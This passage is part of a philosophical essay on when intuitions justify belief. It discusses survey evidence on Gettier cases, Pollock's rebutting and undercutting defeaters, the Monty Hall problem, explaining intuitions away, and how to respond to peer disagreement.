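Rationalists can object that none of these results concern intuitions in Bealer's sense, in which a claim seems necessarily true. Someone who ticks a box may be guessing or may have misread the story. Misreading is common. Hall and colleagues excluded 46 per cent of their participants for failing or skipping at least one question about what had happened in the stories.

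Weinberg, Nichols and Stich expected this objection. They admitted that their experiments could not distinguish intuitions that seem necessarily true from other quick judgements. But if Gettier's readers did not have intuitions of the first kind, such intuitions are probably too rare to support an interesting theory of knowledge. If his readers did have them, a quarter of the Western students at Rutgers apparently did not.

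People's answers can differ from their intuitions, so variation in answers may not reflect variation in intuitions. Bealer would tick "false" for the naive comprehension axiom, though it still seems true to him. A student who ticked "really knows" might likewise have felt some inclination to give the opposite answer. She might also have meant something different by "knows" than Gettier did, as Ernest Sosa has suggested and as the Bengali results make plausible, in which case she and Gettier do not disagree.

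A stricter definition would exclude more of the survey answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk Ludwig defines an intuition as a belief that someone forms *solely* because she is competent with the concepts involved. If reading about Dave first makes a student more willing to say that Charles knows, her answer does not come from competence alone, so it would not count as an intuition. But neither students nor professional philosophers could tell by introspection whether their own answers met this condition, just as they could not tell whether they fully possessed a concept in Bealer's sense.

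Defenders of the objection seldom mention that it also rules out survey results that favor rationalism. If survey answers are not evidence about rational intuition, then rationalists cannot cite the 23 sites where most people agreed with Gettier as support for their view.

Still, the objection holds for the most basic cases. These researchers did not ask anyone whether "if P, then not not-P" is true, or whether a surface can be red and green all over, and their results are no reason to doubt such propositions.

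### Whether philosophers do better

Another reply is that students' opinions about knowledge matter no more than their opinions about particle physics, because philosophers have spent years learning which details of a story are relevant. Antti Kauppinen has argued that philosophers want the intuitions people have after careful reflection, and a survey does not collect those.

Machery and colleagues found some support for the value of reflection. They gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. The odds of sharing Gettier's intuition were two to three times as high among people who solved all three puzzles as among those who solved none, even after the researchers allowed for culture, age and gender. This shows that reflective people tend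 to agree with philosophers, but not that anyone changed their mind by reflecting on Paul's case. Earlier studies had found no effect of reflection.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are a serious problem for the reply from expertise. They found that training, familiarity with the cases and time to think, which a defender of philosophers' moral intuitions would naturally cite as protection from irrelevant influences, did not help. In 2022 Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists for five well-known biases. The ethicists had a slight advantage over other people in some cases but were still susceptible to several of the biases.

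These studies concern trolleys, diseases and other moral choices. An expert can be unreliable in one area and good in another, so the results do not show that philosophers are bad judges of Gettier cases. But they do mean that anyone who claims expertise has to explain what it consists in. Physicists can point to their predictions and chess players to games they have won, while philosophers can mostly point to the agreement of other philosophers.

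That agreement may arise because philosophy courses teach students to have the accepted intuitions, or drive away those who do not have them, as Weinberg, Nichols and Stich suspected. They offered only anecdotes, but the worry is fair, because students who reject the accepted verdict on Gettier's cases are unlikely to enjoy seminars that assume it. The surveys have made this explanation much less plausible for Gettier's verdict, because people who never took such seminars mostly agree with it. But a survey at 19 sites found that people generally do not think that knowledge depends on how much is at stake for the person who has it, whereas many philosophers have the opposite intuition. Either philosophers have noticed something that others miss or they have talked one another into this intuition, and we cannot tell which from the surveys.

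### Agreement and accuracy

Jennifer Nagel has a plausible explanation of why everyone might agree that Paul does not know. Working out what other people know is part of a basic human ability to understand minds, so we should expect it to work in much the same way everywhere. But such agreement would not show that the intuition is correct, because a mistake can be just as widely shared. Most people's first answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, is ten cents, which is wrong.

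Disagreement is better evidence about accuracy than agreement is. Half of Hall and colleagues' participants said that the man who picked out a real barn among fakes knew it was a barn, and half said he did not. If they all meant the same thing by "knows", half of them were wrong, whichever answer is correct. The split was the same in every country, but that does not make the error rate any lower. Critics and defenders of intuition have argued so much about differences between groups that they have tended to neglect the much larger differences within them.

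The same reasoning limits how many people can be wrong about Paul's story, but only if Gettier is right. At a site where 80 per cent deny that Paul knows, 20 per cent are wrong if he doesn't know, but 80 per cent are wrong if he does. The survey results don't establish whether he knows.

A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives an example of stable intuitions that cannot all be true. Two people behave identically, but one, through bad luck, causes a terrible accident. It seems that the unlucky one deserves a lot of blame, that the other deserves relatively little, and that a difference in luck alone cannot change how much blame someone deserves. The author has all three intuitions, and they are stable over time. As with the heap, at least one of them is false, and no amount of further polling would reveal which.

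## How to tell when an intuitive belief is defeated

Someone can find three claims about luck and blame obvious while knowing that at least one is false. Moderate rationalists say each intuition gives her prima facie justification, so they must also explain how she can lose it. Philosophers call whatever removes justification a defeater, and many start from John Pollock's classification in *Defeasible Reasoning*.

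### Rebutting and undercutting

Suppose a woman has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. In Pollock's terms, she now has a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that her belief is false. It does not have to be conclusive. Herbert might be mistaken, whereas seeing a black swan would settle the matter, but either would give her a reason to withdraw her conclusion while still believing that the swans she saw were white.

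Now Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has said nothing about swans, and Herbert may have been right by luck, but she can no longer rely on Herbert's word. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the ground of a belief does not support it in this case. Here it defeats Herbert's testimony, which was itself a defeater, so the swans she has seen justify her original belief again. If she later learns that Simon lost a job to Herbert and criticizes him to everyone, she has reason to doubt Simon's remark, and her original belief is defeated again.

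A strong enough rebutting defeater can justify believing the opposite, but an undercutting defeater cannot. Huemer imagines having the intuition that incest is wrong and then getting good evidence that evolution or his culture produced it. He would then have a reason to stop relying on the intuition, but no reason to think that incest is permissible. Huemer holds that only other moral intuitions can rebut a moral intuition, because he thinks no moral conclusion follows from non-moral facts alone.

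A belief can remain justified despite an undercutting defeater if it has another good ground. A man who learns that red lamps light a room can no longer trust how its walls look, but he can still believe that they are red if he remembers buying the red paint. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) discusses Scott Sturgeon's objections to Pollock. Sturgeon argues that undercutting defeaters work only in combination with a person's beliefs about what her belief is based on. If he is right, it is hard to tell when an intuitive belief has been undercut, because people often cannot say whether they believe something because it seems true or because of an argument they have half forgotten.

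### Testing for defeaters

The main defeaters of intuitive beliefs call for different checks:

| What the person learns | Kind of defeater | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief leads to a contradiction | Rebutting | Go through the derivation and ask whether any other premise is less evident |
| There is a counterexample | Rebutting | Check that the case is possible and that her claim really covers it |
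| A stronger intuition conflicts with it | Rebutting | State both precisely, then consider them together |
| She has a poor grasp of the concept | Undercutting | Try to explain the concept and apply it to unfamiliar cases |
| She is biased or tired | Undercutting | Ask which answer the bias favours, and think again after a rest |
| Informed people disagree | Either or both | Find out what they know and whether they judged independently |
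| Something other than its truth explains the intuition | Undercutting | Check that the explanation is true and covers this intuition |

A contradiction such as Russell's shows that some claims cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. Someone faced with a counterexample may want to save the generalisation by weakening it. Huemer notes that "adultery is wrong" could become "adultery is wrong in typical cases", but the new version does not specify which unusual cases are exceptions.

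A student may find it obvious that a valid argument cannot have a false premise, because in everyday speech a "valid" point is a good one. If someone asks her to explain the word, she will discover that logicians mean only that the conclusion follows from the premises. A subtler mistake is to confuse what is odd to say with what is false. Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Weatherson (2003) explains in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that it is odd to call an action voluntary unless something about it is suspect, but an innocent scratch of the head is still voluntary.

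Biases usually favour particular answers. If a man who loves steak finds it obvious that animals' interests hardly matter, he should be suspicious of that intuition because it suits him. The opposite intuition, that their interests matter a great deal, could also be wrong, but not because of his appetite. He should be cautious even without proof that he is biased. Courts keep a defendant's relatives off the jury because their feelings might affect their judgement, without first showing that they have.

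Tiredness is easier to deal with because a person can reconsider the intuition after resting. Late at night, someone might accept the inference from "some A are B" and "some B are C" to "some A are C". In the morning, she may realize that the inference is invalid because some cats are pets and some pets are dogs, but no cats are dogs.

Philosophers disagree about whether an unjustified belief can defeat the justification for another belief. Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* argues that it can. Suppose a woman becomes convinced, for no reason, that her coffee contains a drug that makes falsehoods seem obvious. It would be strange for her to trust her intuitions while believing this, though the better remedy is to give up the belief about the coffee.

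### Monty Hall

The Monty Hall problem shows how several defeaters can bear on a single intuition. The game has these rules:

1. A car is behind one of three doors, with a probability of 1/3 for each, and there are goats behind the other two.
2. The contestant chooses a door, which stays shut.
3. The host knows where the car is. He always opens one of the other two doors and always reveals a goat. If both hide goats, he chooses between them at random.
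4. He always offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining closed door.

Suppose she chooses door 1 and the host opens door 3. Two doors are left, so it seems that each has a probability of 1/2 and that switching makes no difference.

If the car is behind door 1, the host had a probability of 1/2 of opening door 3. If it is behind door 2, he was certain to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he could not have opened it. By Bayes' rule,

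P(car behind 2, given that he opens 3) = (1 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3) = 2/3.

The probability that the prize is behind Door 1 is therefore 1/3, and switching doubles her chance of winning. This agrees with the shorter argument that switching wins whenever her first choice was wrong.

The columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in *Parade* magazine in 1990. About 10,000 readers wrote to her, most of them to say she was wrong. The mathematician Paul Erdős is said to have resisted the answer too, until he saw a computer simulation.

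Anyone can run such a trial. In 1,000 games of always switching, the contestant should win about 667. If the chances were equal, she should win about 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2), or about 15.8. A result of 667 would then be more than ten standard deviations above the expected number, and the probability of winning at least that many games by luck would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

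The proof and the trial are both rebutting defeaters, because each is a reason to think that switching does make a difference. The trial comes from experience and does not explain why switching is better. A psychologist might add that people divide the probability equally among the remaining options without thinking about how the host chose a door. This explanation is an undercutting defeater, because on its own it gives a reason to distrust the answer 1/2 but no reason to prefer 2/3. Each defeater can also fail without the others failing. If a bug in the simulation had counted some losses as wins, the trial would no longer be a good reason to switch, but the proof still would be.

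The intuition would be right if the host had forgotten where the car was and opened one of the other two doors at random. In 900 such games, the contestant's first choice would be right 300 times. In the other 600, the host would reveal the car 300 times and a goat 300 times. That leaves 600 games in which a goat appears, and she would win 300 of them by staying and 300 by switching.

In the Monty Hall problem, the intuition that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car often survives the proof that they aren't, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion survives measurement. The intuition apparently depends on there being two closed doors and not on whether the contestant knows the proof. She therefore has no more reason to doubt the proof than to doubt her ruler when the lines still look unequal. It may help her to imagine 100 doors. She picks one, the host opens 98 others without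 revealing the car, and the other closed door starts to seem more likely to hide it.

### Which intuition should yield

Often no proof or trial can decide between two intuitions. Pollock describes someone in a windowless room. Jones tells her that it is raining outside, and then Smith, who is just as reliable, tells her that it is not. The reports defeat each other, so she should not form a belief either way. Two equally trustworthy intuitions that conflict would leave her in the same position, and she would need a reason to trust one more than the other.

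Huemer favours formal principles, which contain no claims about what is good or bad. He uses them to challenge the common view that it is wrong to harm people in certain ways even when others would gain slightly more than the victims lose. Most people think, for instance, that a driver may not run over a child to get two dying passengers to hospital in time.

Huemer then imagines two acts that affect only two people:

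| Act | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

Suppose intuition tells us that a certain kind of harm is always wrong, and that acts A and B each involve harm of this kind. Then both acts are wrong. One of Huemer's formal principles is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. But doing both makes Ann and Ben better off and leaves nobody worse off. If the case is possible, the intuition conflicts with the principle. Huemer admits that a defender of the intuition might reject the principle, or define the forbidden kind of harm so that the case cannot arise.

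The principle that two wrong acts are also wrong when done together is less secure than it looks. Suppose two drugs each kill a patient when given alone but cure him when given together. Giving either seems wrong, yet giving both is fine. Huemer also has a more careful version, on which doing both A and B is wrong if A is wrong and B would be wrong *given that one does A*. The drugs are not a counterexample to this version, because once the doctor has given one drug, she ought to give the other. But the simpler version also seemed to be a truth about wrongness itself until the drug case showed that it needed correcting.

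Huemer would say that people abandon an ordinary generalisation as soon as they see a good counterexample, but call a counterexample to a truly formal principle a paradox. The philosopher Stuart Rachels compared a year of ecstasy with two years of slightly less intense pleasure, then four years of slightly less again, and so on, until the pleasure is barely noticeable but lasts for an enormous time. Each stage seems better than the one before it, but the last seems worse than the first. This is puzzling because we are so sure of the principle that if each stage in a series is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. Huemer takes our reaction as a sign that we have seen why the principle must be true. But it may only be a sign of how firmly we believe it, since people also called Russell's contradiction a paradox, and almost everyone then gave up naive comprehension,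 the principle that every condition defines a set.

Weatherson would sometimes reject an intuition about a particular case in order to keep a simple theory. He observes that epistemologists usually abandon a theory of knowledge after one good counterexample, whereas moral philosophers treat counterexamples to utilitarianism as a problem but keep discussing the theory. He judges a theory by how many intuitions it respects, whether its general consequences are acceptable, how simple it is, and whether it picks out something theoretically important. For example, people once called whales fish because they live in the sea, but living in the sea turned out to matter less than other similarities among fish.

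Logicians make similar trade-offs. It seems wrong that a contradiction entails everything, but the result follows from rules that seem obvious:

1. Grass is green, and grass is not green.
2. So grass is green or the Moon is made of cheese.
3. But grass is not green.
4. So the Moon is made of cheese.

Most logicians accept this surprising result because avoiding it would mean giving up one of the rules or the ability to chain valid steps together.

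Weatherson makes the same kind of trade-off when he suggests that we might keep the old definition of knowledge, though he admits that this is perhaps not likely to be right. One could object that if we started saying that Smith knows, we would merely be giving the word "know" a new meaning. Weatherson replies that people who said whales were fish were mistaken, even though they used the word "fish" as their neighbours did. In his view, a word stands for the most significant and unified thing that fits our use of it closely enough.

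Peter Klein used this standard against Weatherson. In some justified true beliefs the truth is connected with the justification, while in others, such as Smith's belief about the ten coins, the two occur together by coincidence. If these are different kinds of thing, "justified true belief" is a short description of a mixed category, and Weatherson loses his main reason for overriding the intuition. Weatherson himself finds this reply persuasive at first sight. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* also considers his defence and concludes that knowledge is something other than justified true belief. Weatherson is still right that one conflicting intuition does not automatically refute a theory, but the Gettier case is a poor example of this, because the intuition draws attention to a real difference.

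### Explaining an intuition away

Philosophers who reject an intuition often try to explain why people have it. Ichikawa (2009), in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, gives the example of someone who thinks the video game character Sonic collected gold coins because she has confused him with Mario. Sonic actually collected rings. To explain away an intuition in this way, a philosopher needs a true psychological claim that predicts the intuition without relying on its being correct.

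Many attempts fail because the psychological claim is false. Suppose you read in *The Times* that Manchester United won, and you know that *The Guardian*, which you haven't seen, also reported the result. You deduce that either both papers correctly reported a win or *The Guardian* made a mistake. It seems that you don't know this, although you deduced it from things you know. John Hawthorne suggested that such "either-or" knowledge is useless, since you would abandon it if you discovered that *The Times* was wrong, and that people mistake useless knowledge for ignorance. Ichikawa replies that anyone who knows that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii also knows that he was born in Hawaii or Rhode Island. This knowledge is just as useless, but nobody denies that it is knowledge.

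Hawthorne could say that people make the mistake only about a narrower class of statements. But his opponents may think people are right about that class, so he would beg the question if he assumed they were mistaken.

Ichikawa thinks Tamara Horowitz did better in 1998. Most people would let one person drown to save five others, but would not run over someone trapped on a road in order to reach the five in time. Horowitz connected this with the way people treat gains and losses. If you give people $300 and offer them either another $100 or a coin toss for $200, most take the $100. If you give them $500 and make them choose between returning $100 and tossing a coin to decide whether they return $200, most gamble. Both choices are between a certain $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500. Similarly, saving one of six drowning people looks like a gain, while the death of the person on the road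 looks like a loss.

Ichikawa accepts this explanation, but it may have the same weakness as the narrower version of Hawthorne's. In the money example, everyone can see that only the description differs. But someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will say that taking the life of a person who was in no danger is a real difference, and that people are right to care about it. Horowitz's explanation succeeds only if the tendency is a mistake in the moral case too.

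In brain-imaging experiments, Joshua Greene found that people react more emotionally to pushing a man in front of a trolley than to diverting it with a switch. Peter Singer suggested that this might explain away the difference in their intuitions about the two cases. Killoren (2010), in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, replies that emotions could be evidence of wrongness without making anything wrong, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature without making the room warm. Open-heart surgery disgusts many people but does not seem wrong to them, so disgust and the reaction to the push may be different kinds of response.

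The explanation of the Monty Hall intuition gives a stronger reason to doubt it if people answer the same way whether or not the host knows where the car is. The correct answers differ, so this would show that whatever produces the intuition isn't sensitive to a fact that matters. Intuitions about necessary truths can usefully be tested the same way, by checking how the same way of thinking performs on similar questions with different answers.

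Ichikawa thinks a philosopher can sometimes reject an intuition without explaining it away. A geologist can know that the Earth is more than a million years old without knowing why some people think otherwise. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judged it more likely that a woman called Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so we can know that this judgment is wrong before we have any theory about why people make it. An explanation is most useful when someone has two conflicting intuitions and no proof. If she learns that she would probably have one of them even if it were false, she has a reason to trust the other.

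### Whether disagreement requires suspending belief

Students in Richard Feldman's course on religion disagreed about many religious questions but concluded that "reasonable people can disagree". *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* examines what that tolerant attitude could amount to. In Feldman's best-known example, two friends with equally good eyesight look out of the same window, and only one seems to see somebody on the lawn. Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement once they find out that they disagree, since neither has any reason to think that the other made the mistake.

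A calculation supports him. Suppose two people each answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the reverse is equally probable, so each has an even chance of being right. If the second person is right only 80 per cent of the time, the figures are 0.18 and 0.08. The first person's chance is then about 69 per cent, so she should lose some confidence but does not have to suspend judgement.

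Epistemic peers are people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. Catherine Elgin explains in Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* that Feldman thinks peers who disagree should suspend belief, whereas David Christensen thinks they should become less confident, though perhaps not so much that they suspend belief. Killoren considers how a critic could argue that moral intuition is no better than tossing a coin if peers' opinions deserve equal weight. He rejects that conclusion.

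A disagreement can itself be evidence about who made the mistake, which is a difficulty for the equal weight view. In Christensen's example, two friends equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. If one gets $43 and the other $45, both should become less confident. But if the other gets $450, more than the whole bill, the first can reasonably conclude that her friend made the mistake. Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view also ignores how well people have reasoned. If one person follows a proof correctly and an equally able colleague misreads a symbol, it is odd to say that both should end up half convinced. Applied to itself, the view also gives its supporters reason to doubt it, since many able philosophers reject it.

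Kelly's objection is stronger for short proofs than for intuitions. Someone who has followed a proof can go through it again with her colleague and find the misread symbol. Two people who have thought carefully about the same imaginary case and still have different intuitions about it may have nothing further to check, and their situation is much more like the one at the window.

The number of people who disagree also matters less when most of them have made the same mistake. This was true of vos Savant's thousands of critics, so the last thousand letters added hardly any evidence to the first. She also had a proof that they had overlooked how the host chooses which door to open. Their disagreement would have been a reason to check her answer, but once she had checked it, the proof defeated that reason.

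*On appeals to intuition* defends Moti Mizrahi's view that a philosopher's appeal to intuition is weak unless the relevant philosophers agree about it. Mizrahi thinks that if something seems true to only one philosopher, that philosopher is probably mistaken, just as a person who alone sees a pink elephant is probably hallucinating. But a person can be the only one to see a deer because nobody else is looking at the right part of the wood. An unusual intuition is suspicious when others have understood the question and considered the same details, and much less so when they have not.

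Mizrahi's *Your Appeals to Intuition Have No Power Here!* also argues that philosophers aim to persuade one another rationally, that they can do so only with public evidence, and that intuitions are not public. Telling someone "this seems true to me" is a poor way to persuade her, but Gettier published a story that every reader could consider for herself, and most readers then had the intuition too. Evidence that cannot persuade anyone else may also justify a person's own belief. For example, an innocent man's memory of being at home alone on the night of a crime may justify his belief that he is innocent, even if he cannot convince a jury.

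### Whether experience can defeat a priori justification

In the Monty Hall trial, experience counts against a belief that seemed true on reflection. Kitcher and Putnam would say that this belief, like the belief in Euclid's postulate, was never justified a priori, because experience could challenge it.

Hawthorne's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that this standard is too demanding. Someone who has carefully worked through a mathematical proof could get evidence that he is going mad, that he has a bad record with such proofs, or that something around him is distorting his thinking. He would be unreasonable to ignore this evidence, even if the proof is correct. Checking the proof again would not help much, because whatever was wrong with his judgement the first time might still be wrong the second time.

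Kitcher could agree about what the mathematician should do and still conclude that the mathematician's justification was never a priori. Albert Casullo replies that what supports a belief is a separate question from what could defeat it. The mathematician's belief rests on his proof, and he used no evidence about his sanity in constructing it. Reflection can also defeat a belief based on experience. Someone looking at a model might seem to see a staircase that climbs all the way round a square and returns to its lowest step, then realise on reflection that such a staircase is impossible. Her belief was still based on sight, although reflection defeated it.

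The case is harder when experience restores the justification. Suppose the mathematician's doctor tells him that the laboratory mixed up his test results and that he is well. He can now believe the theorem again, but only because he has some empirical evidence. It seems better to say that the doctor has removed an obstacle than to say, as a follower of Kitcher might, that the mathematician's justification has become partly empirical. Somebody who heard the doctor's news without having seen the proof would have no reason to believe the theorem.

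Casullo and Hawthorne's account is more useful because it lets us describe what reflection contributes while allowing that other things matter too. If Kitcher and Putnam only want to reserve "a priori" for justification that experience could never defeat, then hardly anyone has a priori justification, since a person could get evidence on almost any subject that her judgement is impaired.

### A defeater and the possibility of error

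A mathematician has a defeater if he receives a worrying diagnosis, but not if he merely reflects that mathematicians sometimes go mad. The diagnosis concerns him and the reasoning he has just done, while the general thought applies equally to all his beliefs, including the belief that some mathematicians have gone mad.

A defeater need not concern one particular person or occasion. If a proof has 200 steps, and a student gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, she has only about an 82 per cent chance of getting all 200 right. Her record gives her a reason to be less than certain, even if she cannot find a mistake. The track-record argument is meant to extend this reasoning to intuition in general, but it requires an error rate for the kind of intuition in question.

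A contestant who has never heard of the Monty Hall problem but knows how often people go wrong about probability has a reason to work out the odds before she trusts her first impression. If she knows that Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, she has no comparable reason to measure Ann and Carl before concluding that Ann is taller than Carl.
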